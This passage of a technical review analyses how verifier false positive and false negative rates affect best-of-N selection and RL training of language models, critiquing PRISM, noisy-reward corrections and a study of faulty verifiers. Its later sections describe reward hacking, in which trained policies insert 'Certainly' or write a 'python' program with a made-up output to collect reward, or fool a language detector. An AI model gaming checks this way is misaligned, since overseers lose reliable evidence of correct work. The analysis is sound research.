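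Discarding the negative margins can be justified, because a lookahead step that the PRM prefers may be a good continuation that was mislabelled. That reason is weaker for the human-labelled pairs, more than half of which were also removed. The obvious experiment is to restore those pairs and see whether the PRM improves, but the published ablations don't include it.

### Lower FPR, higher FNR

The table shows the results on PRMBench. J comes from the published TPR and FPR.

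| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | FPR | FNR | Youden's J | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69.34% | 4.27% | 0.26 | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.13% | 7.10% | 0.31 | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, curriculum | 60.58% | 7.20% | 0.32 | 67.3 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.00% | 6.00% | 0.27 | 65.6 |
| PRISM: pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, curriculum | 47.13% | 12.69% | 0.40 | 68.0 |

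PRISM cut the false positive rate by 22 percentage points but tripled the false negative rate. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade because they proved that false positives limit what best-of-N can achieve, while false negatives only slow it down.

If label imbalance were the main cause of the leniency, further training on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps should have removed much of it, but FPR fell by only about 2 points in the cross-entropy row. The retraining may have been too short to undo what the PRM had learned before. Even so, the choice of loss function evidently mattered more here than the balance of the data.

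The curriculum made little difference with 12,000 pairs. Its effect with lookahead pairs is unknown, because there is no result for the larger dataset without it. Training on harder pairs does seem to make the verifier less lenient. In a variant with different bins, FPR fell from 65.58% after the easiest round to 49.0% after the hardest. FNR rose from 5.4% to 11.0%, but J still improved from 0.29 to 0.40.

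### Better discrimination or a higher threshold?

The rise in J from 0.26 to 0.40 suggests that PRISM did more than make the PRM stricter. But J also depends on the threshold, so we need to know what J the original PRM could reach at a higher threshold.

We can roughly estimate the effect of raising the unchanged PRM's threshold, without retraining, by assuming that the scores of correct steps and of wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width on a suitable scale. The PRM's error rates then imply that the centres of the curves are 1.18 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold until FNR reaches 12.69% would lower FPR to about 49% and raise J to 0.39 and PRMScore to about 68, almost the same as PRISM's results.

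Agrawal and colleagues also retrained ReasonEval-7B, and the same calculation is even less favourable to retraining for this model. Its FPR fell from about 79% to 61.7%, while its FNR rose from about 4.5% to 13.6%. Raising the threshold without retraining would give an FPR of about 58% at the same FNR.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so this calculation doesn't prove that PRISM only shifted the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues provide better evidence in a plot that compares FPR and FNR at many thresholds. They report that PRISM has a better trade-off than the unchanged PRM, which would mean that discrimination improved too. Their tables don't compare FPR at the same FNR, so the size of the improvement is harder to judge.

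The PRISM paper also offers a proof that pairwise training gives a lower FPR than cross-entropy at any given TPR. The proof assumes that, relative to cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps by a fixed amount and lowers the scores of wrong steps by the same amount. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption. The supporting plot covers only wrong steps, and the results for correct steps suggest that their scores fell. Higher scores would leave fewer correct steps below a fixed threshold, but FNR was 12.69% with PRISM and 6.00% with cross-entropy.

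PRISM raised PRMScore by far the most for circular reasoning, from 55.0 to 66.0 by the last round. The score for redundant steps rose from 49.1 to 53.5. These are the categories in which a step can be true but out of place, much like the wrong steps that lookahead creates. The average for the four categories that cover factual errors, contradictions, misapplied rules and confident falsehoods was 71.0 both before and after, and the score for confident falsehoods fell from 78.5 to 75.6. Missing conditions were an exception to this pattern, as their score rose from 57.7 to 62.4.

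ProcessBench is a useful check because it contains errors that models made on their own. The table compares the unchanged PRM with PRISM after the last round reported for this benchmark. (In the original table, two of the Omni-MATH columns appear to be swapped.)

| Dataset | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0% → 73.4% | 96.4% → 93.8% | 81.8 → 82.4 |
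| MATH | 67.0% → 72.6% | 91.1% → 82.0% | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6% → 58.5% | 85.5% → 72.6% | 66.7 → 64.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8% → 57.8% | 83.4% → 72.6% | 66.1 → 64.8 |

PRISM located 2 to 6 points more of the errors, but it also rejected far more correct solutions on the three harder datasets, and F1 stayed flat or fell. These results don't support the claim in the study's abstract that PRISM improves F1 on both benchmarks. The retrained PRM looks much more like a stricter one than one that is better at telling correct work from wrong.

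### Search and training with the new PRM

Agrawal and colleagues also used PRISM to guide beam search and to choose among sampled solutions (best-of-N). They tested it on 100 problems from MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH), on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and on programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. PRISM did better than the unchanged PRM in every test, with gains of up to 22% in beam search and 33% in best-of-N. The gains were especially large when the solutions came from a Llama model, even though the PRM was built on Qwen. These are the study's most encouraging results, because a PRM is more useful if it leads to better answers, regardless of its F1 score.

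They don't show that PRISM ranks solutions better, however, because lowering every score by the same amount could also have changed which answers were chosen. Agrawal and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and picked the answer with the highest total, rather than keeping the single best solution. If three solutions with answer A score 0.7 each and two with answer B score 0.95 each, A wins 2.1 to 1.9. Subtracting 0.3 from every score makes B win 1.3 to 1.2. A stricter PRM gives less weight to the number of solutions and more to the differences between their scores, so rescaling the original PRM's scores might produce some of the gain.

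Guided search also uses the PRM's scores to choose which partial solutions to continue, and shifting all the scores equally wouldn't change the ranking. Better results in guided search are therefore stronger evidence of better ranking, though the same voting rule still determined the final answer.

In the last experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with rewards from either PRM.

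| Test | Trained with the unchanged PRM | Trained with PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AMC | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| GSM8K | 31.16% | 42.53% |
| MATH-500 | 14.20% | 15.80% |
| Minerva | 6.25% | 5.88% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.04% | 4.00% |

The gain of 11 points on GSM8K is too large to come from a few lucky answers. The other differences are small in absolute terms. If the test sets have their usual sizes, the policy trained with PRISM solved 8 AMC problems instead of 3, and 79 MATH-500 problems instead of 71. It solved one fewer problem on Minerva and seven fewer on OlympiadBench. GSM8K is also the easiest of these tests, and the only part of ProcessBench where PRISM's F1 rose.

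Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a better balance between FPR and FNR leads directly to a more capable policy. One comparison per test can't establish that, particularly since repeated training runs with the same reward can end at different scores. The table also leaves out the policy's results before training, so we can't tell whether PRISM improved the policy on GSM8K or only damaged it less than the unchanged PRM did.

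## Random errors: what a fixed rate of wrong verdicts does to selection and training

PRISM made a verifier accept fewer wrong steps but reject more correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The harm is easiest to calculate when errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the output is correct. The FPR and FNR then fully describe a verifier that gives a yes/no verdict on each output.

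### The limit on best-of-N

Let p be the share of the policy's outputs that are correct. The verifier accepts a share

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

of all outputs, where the first term counts the correct ones and the second the wrong ones. Among N samples, it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. The program can't rank the accepted outputs, so it picks one at random. For large N, the chance of a correct pick is therefore the share of accepted outputs that are correct:

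p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

Agrawal and colleagues state two special cases of this limit as a theorem. If FNR is 0 and FPR is above 0, the limit is p / [p + (1 − p)FPR], which is below 1. If FPR is 0 and FNR is below 1, the limit is 1, because every accepted output is correct and more samples make up for the false rejections. This theorem is the basis for their view that PRISM's extra false negatives only slow best-of-N.

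The second half of the theorem holds only if the verifier never accepts a wrong output. Otherwise, false negatives lower the cap too. With p = 0.3 and FPR = 0.2, the cap is 0.68 if FNR is 0, but 0.52 if FNR is 0.5. The false rejections halve the number of correct outputs accepted without changing the number of wrong outputs accepted.

Even a very low FPR doesn't satisfy the condition when problems are hard. For the harsh AceMath-7B-RM in the survey by Gupta and Joshi (FPR 2.0%, FNR 39.2%), the limit is 38% on a problem the policy solves 2% of the time. Without the false rejections, it would be 51%.

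The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of a correct pick = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

Halving TPR does as much damage as doubling FPR, because both halve the ratio of TPR to FPR. Still, Agrawal and colleagues have a point about prioritizing a lower FPR. If a verifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, cutting FPR by five percentage points doubles the ratio, while raising TPR by five points increases it by only 6%.

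To apply this to PRISM's trade, suppose a verifier judged whole solutions at the rates the Qwen PRM has for steps on PRMBench, with p = 0.3. Retraining would raise the limit from 37% to 44%, so the trade is worthwhile. If false negatives had no effect on the limit, it would have risen from 38% to 48%.

The limit also differs between verifiers with the same J. The table shows best-of-N accuracy at p = 0.3 for the two invented verifiers introduced at the start. The lenient one has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.45, and the harsh one has a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.05, so J is 0.5 for both. If a verifier rejects all N outputs, the program picks one of them at random.

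| N | Lenient verifier | Harsh verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 47.5% | 71.5% |
| 16 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Limit | 47.5% | 82.5% |

The two verifiers perform identically at N = 2 because the result there depends only on J. Given one correct and one wrong output, a verifier with random errors selects the wrong one with probability (1 − J)/2 if ties are broken at random. This probability, the selection error, is 25% for both verifiers. With more samples, the lenient verifier soon stops improving because nearly every batch contains several accepted outputs, and over half of those are wrong. The harsh verifier keeps improving because it is less likely to reject every output in a larger batch.

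A verifier that returns graded scores can rank the outputs it accepts, so its FPR at one threshold doesn't determine its theoretical limit. Gupta and Joshi report that the limit instead depends on how many correct outputs the verifier still accepts when the threshold is high enough to reject almost all wrong ones. Tests with few samples can't predict this limit.

### Why J matters in training

In reinforcement learning, a correct output earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap between them is J = TPR − FPR. GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), so the gap in average advantage is J/σ.

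Rad and colleagues build a model of training on this gap. For a single problem, it reduces to

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where p is again the share of correct outputs, t is training time and η is the learning rate. (They write the equation for the share of wrong outputs, which only reverses the sign.) Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above 0, the policy improves. If J is 0, there is no systematic change. If J is negative, wrong outputs earn more than correct ones and the policy gets worse.

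In this model, any verifier with J above 0 eventually leads to the same perfect accuracy, and noise affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate" and estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. The exception is problems the policy never solves (p = 0), where nothing changes because there is no correct output to reinforce.

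They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at random at chosen rates. Each group had eight programs and each run lasted 1,410 steps. The table shows the average accuracy of five runs on 594 held-out problems. The untrained policy solved about 12.8% of them.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change |
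|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The order matches the model's prediction, and the sign of J does separate improvement from decline. The results are weaker evidence about "fate", because all runs stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisy ones well behind the clean one. We don't know whether the noisy runs would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave this open too.

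The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much faster than the model predicts. At the policy's starting accuracy, the equation predicts that accuracy will change less than a third as fast with this verifier as with the one with J = 0.3 and an FPR of 0.70, yet it changed seven times as much. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer programs. Programs over the length limit got no reward even if they were otherwise heading toward a correct solution, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

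They also left out the KL penalty, which many training runs impose for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, their model no longer predicts perfect accuracy. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J means that it settles at a lower accuracy, so random noise does affect the final result.

### Opposite leanings with nearly equal J

On PRMBench, RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepts almost every step and Skywork-7B rejects most of them (in the first of Skywork's two sets of figures), but their J values are nearly equal, at 0.08 and about 0.10.

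Suppose RLHFlow and Skywork each judged whole outputs with their PRMBench error rates, in GRPO groups of eight, on a problem the policy solves half the time. A correct output's average advantage would exceed a wrong one's by about 0.19 with RLHFlow and 0.20 with Skywork, compared with 1.86 with a perfect verifier. Either model would therefore provide about a tenth as much training signal per training step as a perfect verifier. RLHFlow would accept all eight outputs in 47% of groups, and those groups would provide no signal.

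RLHFlow and Skywork differ more in best-of-N, where the limit at p = 0.3 is 32% for RLHFlow and 39% for Skywork. The contrast is clearer between Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B, which have equal J values. The limit is 37% for the lenient Qwen model and 46% for the harsh GenPRM.

### Which error is worse for training?

In Rad and colleagues' experiments with the two verifiers at J = 0.3, the policy gained 3.2 points when the verifier made only false negatives and 1.8 when it made only false positives. Rad and colleagues advise developers that false positives are especially dangerous, and they take the result as support for their calculations of how fast errors disappear late in training. But those calculations imply that the verifier with only false positives should be faster in the end, because the share of wrong outputs falls in proportion to 1/t² if FNR is 0 and only 1/t if FNR is above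 0.

The equation above can explain both results, because σ depends on the policy's accuracy. When most outputs are wrong, a verifier with no false positives accepts very few. The rewards then vary little, and dividing by a small σ gives each accepted output a large advantage. At the policy's starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the values are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because most groups contain no accepted output. The value is still higher with only false negatives, which agrees with the experiment.

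The two forces are equal when the policy is right half the time. Above that, the verifier with only false positives exerts the stronger force, because it rejects only wrong outputs, which are then rare. The experiment never reached that range, as even the clean run ended at 20.8%. The difficulty of the problems for the policy therefore probably determines whether false positives or false negatives do more damage at equal J. Repeating the J = 0.3 comparison on problems that the policy already solves 80% of the time would test this.

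This may help with a disagreement that Gupta and Joshi list as open. Plesner and colleagues (2026) advise developers to prioritise precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, while other work in the survey advises maximising J. For best-of-N with many samples, precision is the right target because it is the limit derived above. For training, J sets the direction, and the balance between the two types of error has a smaller effect that can change as the policy improves.

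### How much noise can training tolerate?

Studies of random noise disagree about how much a policy can withstand, partly because their designs differ. The table lists Gupta and Joshi's summaries of results from Lv and colleagues (2025), Plesner and colleagues, El Mansouri and colleagues, and Zhu and Kang (2026). The values of J follow from the flip rates.

| Study | How the verdicts went wrong | Average J | Result |
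|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All verdicts flipped on 40% of questions | 0.2 | Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, 75.9% without noise |
| Lv and colleagues | The same on 30% of questions | 0.4 | Llama-3.1-8B collapsed |
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups flipped, up to 15% | 0.7 or more | Within 2 points of the clean run |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of single verdicts flipped | 0.8 | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
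| El Mansouri and colleagues | Single verdicts flipped | Varied | 0.2 to 30.7 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Reference answers replaced with the model's own mistakes | Not random | 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong, 9.8 with all wrong |

Lv and colleagues also found no learning when they flipped the verdicts on half of the questions, which fits J = 0. With verdicts flipped on 40% of the questions, the policy trains on perfect verdicts for 60% of them and exactly reversed verdicts for the rest, so J is 0.2 only on average across questions. The policy can still improve if what it learns from the questions with correct verdicts carries over to other questions.

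The two designs of Plesner and colleagues show that J alone isn't enough to predict the damage. Flipping 10% of single verdicts leaves a higher J than flipping 15% of groups, yet it did more harm. Groups in which every output is wrong are a likely reason. If all eight verdicts in such a group flip together, all eight outputs get the same reward and the policy learns nothing, just as it would without noise. If each verdict has a separate 10% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 57%, and a single accepted output among eight gets an advantage of 2.65. These false advantages cancel out on average, but they make individual updates much less reliable.

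Zhu and Kang study a different kind of noise, in which a wrong reference answer makes the verifier reject the right answer to that question every time and accept a mistake the model often makes. Gupta and Joshi use this difference to reconcile the claim that noisy data is destructive with the claims by Lv et al. and Plesner et al. that an imperfect verifier can be good enough. This seems right, although the loss of 9.8 points when every reference is wrong is surprisingly small compared with the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B.

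El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty but without the usual clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping improved the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so its absence may partly explain their largest losses.

The policy model can matter more than the reward. One study in the survey rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random (J = 0), and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have seen MATH-500 during its original training, and clipping may reinforce behaviors it already has. Either way, a Qwen model's improvement on MATH-500 under heavy noise isn't good evidence that noise is harmless. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

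### Correcting the rewards for known error rates

If FPR and FNR are known, it is possible to undo the noise on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. The first, which they call the backward correction, replaces the observed reward of 0 or 1 with

(observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

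If the FPR is 0.1 and the FNR is 0.2, the denominator J is 0.7. An accepted output now receives a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong outputs, so their average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Both averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

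The backward correction makes individual rewards less reliable as J shrinks. With RLHFlow's rates, an accepted output would earn 1.6 and a rejected one −10.9, so one false rejection would outweigh several correct acceptances. Cai and colleagues found that the correction also performs worse if developers overestimate the error rates, because the denominator is then too small.

Their second method, the forward correction, needs only the FNR. It weights an accepted output by FNR and a rejected one by FNR − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct outputs then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J. Training directly lowers the probability of wrong outputs, and correct ones become more likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

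Both corrections only rescale or shift the observed reward, and GRPO's normalisation cancels these changes. For example, if the verifier accepts one of four outputs, the corrected rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 give the same advantages (1.73 and −0.58) as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues point this out, so they divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. In the forward version, they also don't subtract the group's mean.

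This makes their results harder to interpret. If errors are random, uncorrected rewards already push the policy in the right direction on average, only J times as strongly. The corrected runs also use different normalisation, which may account for some of the improvement. For example, the forward version still learns from a group in which the verifier rejects all eight outputs, while ordinary GRPO does not. Its results also hardly changed when the researchers gave it FNR values between 0.1 and 0.3 (the true rate was 0.2). A fair control would remove the normalisation without using any error rates.

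The damage in the uncorrected runs is also larger than we would expect from J. After training with noisy rewards, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test unrelated to the training task. With clean rewards it stayed at 73.9%, and with either correction it stayed within 0.3 points of that. Slower learning can't explain a loss of 30 points, so something in the uncorrected setup was probably unstable.

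### Corrections for single steps

Cai and colleagues extend both methods to verifiers that judge every step. They correct each step's verdict separately, then credit each part of the solution with the sum of the corrected rewards from that point on. They give the formulas, but their experiments use verdicts on final answers.

When each step is rewarded, the backward and forward corrections are no longer interchangeable, because shifting every step's reward changes the total more for longer solutions. Without correction, a wrong step receives an average reward equal to the FPR. At an FPR of 0.45, twenty wrong steps receive 9 points on average, almost as much as ten correct steps at a TPR of 0.95. The backward correction changes the average reward to 0 for a wrong step and 1 for a correct one, so the policy can still increase its total by adding correct but unnecessary steps. The forward correction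 gives a correct step 0 on average and a wrong one −J. This removes the incentive to add unnecessary steps, but a policy that is likely to make mistakes could get a higher total by stopping early.

### Estimating the FNR with a second verifier

The forward correction is useful when the main verifier is a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer. Such programs seldom accept a wrong answer, but they often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV, a language-model verifier with 1.5 billion parameters.

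Suppose the program accepts 300 answers and rejects 700. TinyV checks 70 of the rejected answers and accepts 14, which suggests 140 false rejections among the 700. The estimated FNR is 140/(300 + 140), or 32%. The method assumes that every answer the program or TinyV accepts is correct. If TinyV is lenient, the estimate will be too high.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The "rechecked" column shows results with TinyV overturning some rejections but without the correction. The last column shows results with both.

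| Policy | Before training | Program only | Language-model judge only | Rechecked | Rechecked and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method beat the program alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points on every policy. For the smaller Qwen model, TinyV checked only about 9% of the answers and overturned 27% of the rejections it checked.

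Rechecking without the correction should have lowered the FNR, but three of the four policies did worse than with the program alone. TinyV may have accepted enough wrong answers to cancel the benefit. That would fit the runs with only a language-model judge, which gave every policy its worst trained result and left Llama below its starting point. It would also mean that the estimated FNR was too high, and that the gains in the last column depend less on an accurate estimate than the reasoning behind the method implies.

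### When errors depend on style

Both corrections use average error rates, and they fail if errors depend on how an output is written. Suppose half of the wrong outputs open with a stock phrase, and the verifier accepts 60% of those but none of the other wrong outputs. Its average FPR is 0.3. With an FNR of 0, the backward correction gives a reward of 1 for an acceptance and −0.43 for a rejection. Wrong outputs average 0, as intended, but those with the phrase average +0.43 and those without it −0.43, so training still favors the phrase. Once every wrong output contains it, the FPR is 0.6, and a correction that still assumes 0.3 gives wrong outputs an average reward of 0.43.

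Cai and colleagues describe this remaining bias as a covariance. Among equally correct outputs, it measures whether the verifier's errors coincide with features that training can make more or less common. Their corrections remove the bias only if this covariance is zero.

One experiment tested a mild case with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The simulated verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers. Average accuracy was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

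These are large gains, but even here a correct answer in a risky format had a 55% chance of acceptance, compared with only 20% for a wrong answer. Uncorrected training should therefore have helped, and its failure again suggests a problem with the setup. Also, only false negatives depended on format in this test, so a policy could do well by adopting the standard format. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers even with the true error rates. Neither correction has been tested on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

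## Systematic errors in a controlled arithmetic task: delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens in training when a policy can learn to trigger or avoid a verifier's errors and nothing corrects the rewards. The team, mostly at ETH Zurich, added a known fault to a verifier that was always right, then trained policies with the faulty verifier.

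### Errors whose rate changes during training

Gupta and Joshi take their distinction between random and systematic errors from this study. A systematic error depends on features of the problem or the output, such as a word, a format or the size of a numerical mistake.

Even with a fixed verifier, systematic errors can become more or less frequent as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them, while random errors occur at the same rate however the policy changes.

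Egashira and colleagues sort the results by the true reward, which is the share of outputs that are really correct:

- Delay: the true reward rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but ends at a similar level.
- Plateau: it rises and then stalls at a lower level.
- Collapse: it eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

### The task

In each problem, the policy adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. It writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box. A program can check any answer, so the researchers could track the true reward throughout training alongside the reward the policy received.

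They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each training step used 64 new problems with four outputs each, and a full run lasted 500 steps. They set the difficulty so that both policies started with a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with the perfect verifier.

### What each rule did

The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training. The two random rules each flip half of the verdicts, one on wrong answers and the other on correct answers. The format rules depend on `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in the LaTeX typesetting language.

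| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula symbol | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
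| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" may be too mild a term for two of the OLMo results, which end 9 and 13.5 points below the clean run. OLMo might have caught up with more training, but the runs stopped at 500 steps. The two random rules have the same J of 0.5, but false negatives did more damage to OLMo. Rad and colleagues found the reverse on problems their policy rarely solved, which fits the idea that false negatives do more damage once a policy is usually right. Qwen's results show the opposite of OLMo's, but the difference is only 2 points.

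With the near-miss rules, the FPR climbed to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every output then received the same reward, so learning stalled. The width of the tolerance made little difference: under the wider rule, which accepts anything between zero and twice the right answer, performance fell only 2 to 4 points further than under the rule that allows a 10% error.

Some of the progress before a plateau may not be learning in the usual sense. The untrained Qwen model gets 20.6% of sums right with the sampling settings used in training, but 53.3% with less random sampling, so a plateau at 64% is not far above what the model could already do. With 16 attempts per sum, the Qwen policy trained with "Certainly" finds the right answer at least once for 90.0% of problems, compared with 91.0% after clean training, so it mostly lacks reliability. The gap is larger for OLMo, at 82.6% compared with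 96.2%.

### Why false rejections mostly caused delay

A policy loses reward whenever it triggers a systematic false negative, so training pushes it to avoid the outputs that trigger them. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained the formula symbol, both policies first stopped using the symbol and then improved at arithmetic almost as if the verifier were perfect. The FNR fell because the policies no longer produced the outputs that the verifier wrongly rejected.

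The most extreme rule rejected every answer in English, which put the FNR close to 1 at the start. This left almost no learning signal, but a rare correct answer in another language got a large advantage over the rest of its group. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at the arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the format rule.

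The policy could avoid the fault here because it controlled the feature that caused the rejection. Egashira and colleagues describe an exception, in which a verifier rejects every answer to problems in some domain. The policy can't change a problem's domain, so it gets no useful signal there and can at best plateau. Real verifiers may have either kind of fault. A policy could avoid GPT-5-mini's harshness towards long steps, reported in *LUCID*, by writing shorter ones, but it couldn't avoid a verifier's tendency to reject correct work because the problem is hard.

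Avoidance can also have side effects. A policy that switches to Chinese has learned arithmetic, but also a behavior its developers presumably didn't want.

### Why "Certainly" caused a plateau and "python" a collapse

Both words earned the same reward, but the policy behaved differently with each. With "Certainly", it began its answer with the word, then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and then made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

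The collapse is surprising if we look only at J. In the theory of random errors, accuracy falls systematically only if J is negative. But the rules that add false acceptances never reject a correct answer, so J = 1 − FPR, which can't be negative.

Training can change how the policy writes more easily than it can make the policy correct. At the start, ordinary arithmetic earns a reward about one time in five, while an output containing "python" earns it every time. In a group with one such program and three ordinary attempts, there is about a 51% chance that all three ordinary attempts are wrong. When that happens, the update makes invented programs more likely and ordinary arithmetic less likely.

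To measure whether a feature goes with good or bad work, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A* over all outputs that contain feature t

Here A* is the advantage an output would get from the perfect verifier. Suppose one output in a group of four is correct, so its A* is 1.73 and each wrong output has an A* of −0.58. If a phrase appears in the correct output and one wrong output, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 ≈ 0.58. If the phrase appears only in two wrong outputs, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

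The team then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. The phrases came from 10,240 outputs of the untrained model and appeared in 5% to 15% of them. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
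| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The first two phrases are part of the normal working for a sum. Training made both these phrases and correct answers more common, and the true reward reached a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy trained on it came to repeat those instructions without answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage, but it was less than half as common at the start. The policy stopped using it and learned to add nearly as well as with the perfect verifier.

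In general, frequent phrases caused a collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive advantage could still cause a plateau, but those with a negative advantage faded. Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage. The four examples don't support that, since "let me verify" has a negative product and did best, while "reason step by" has a more negative one and did worst.

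Egashira and colleagues say that rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage fade because the true reward doesn't reinforce them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the faulty verifier rewards every output that contains the phrase. Part of the explanation may be that the policy is learning arithmetic at the same time as it learns to use the phrase. Outputs with the phrase always get a reward of 1, while the average reward for outputs without it equals the policy's current accuracy, so the benefit of using the phrase shrinks as the policy gets better at arithmetic. A common phrase can spread before that happens, but a rare one may not get enough updates.

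Another of their experiments fits this account. When the verifier accepted "python" outputs half the time, the policies didn't exploit the word and training was close to ideal. At that rate, invented programs earned 0.5 on average, which is less than ordinary working earns once the policy gets most sums right. When the verifier accepted "python" outputs 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. Conditional advantage can't explain the difference, because it depends on the true verdicts and not on how often the faulty rule applies.

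The case of the word "python" is also a reason not to rely on these two factors for prediction. Egashira and colleagues report that a complete collapse is possible even when the initial FPR is very low, meaning that few wrong outputs contain the trigger at first. A rare trigger that goes with bad work should have faded if it followed the pattern for phrases. They chose phrases for the larger experiment partly because single words gave less consistent results. A developer would also need to know the trigger in advance and have true verdicts on a sample of outputs to compute its conditional advantage.

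### Lower error rates with worse outcomes

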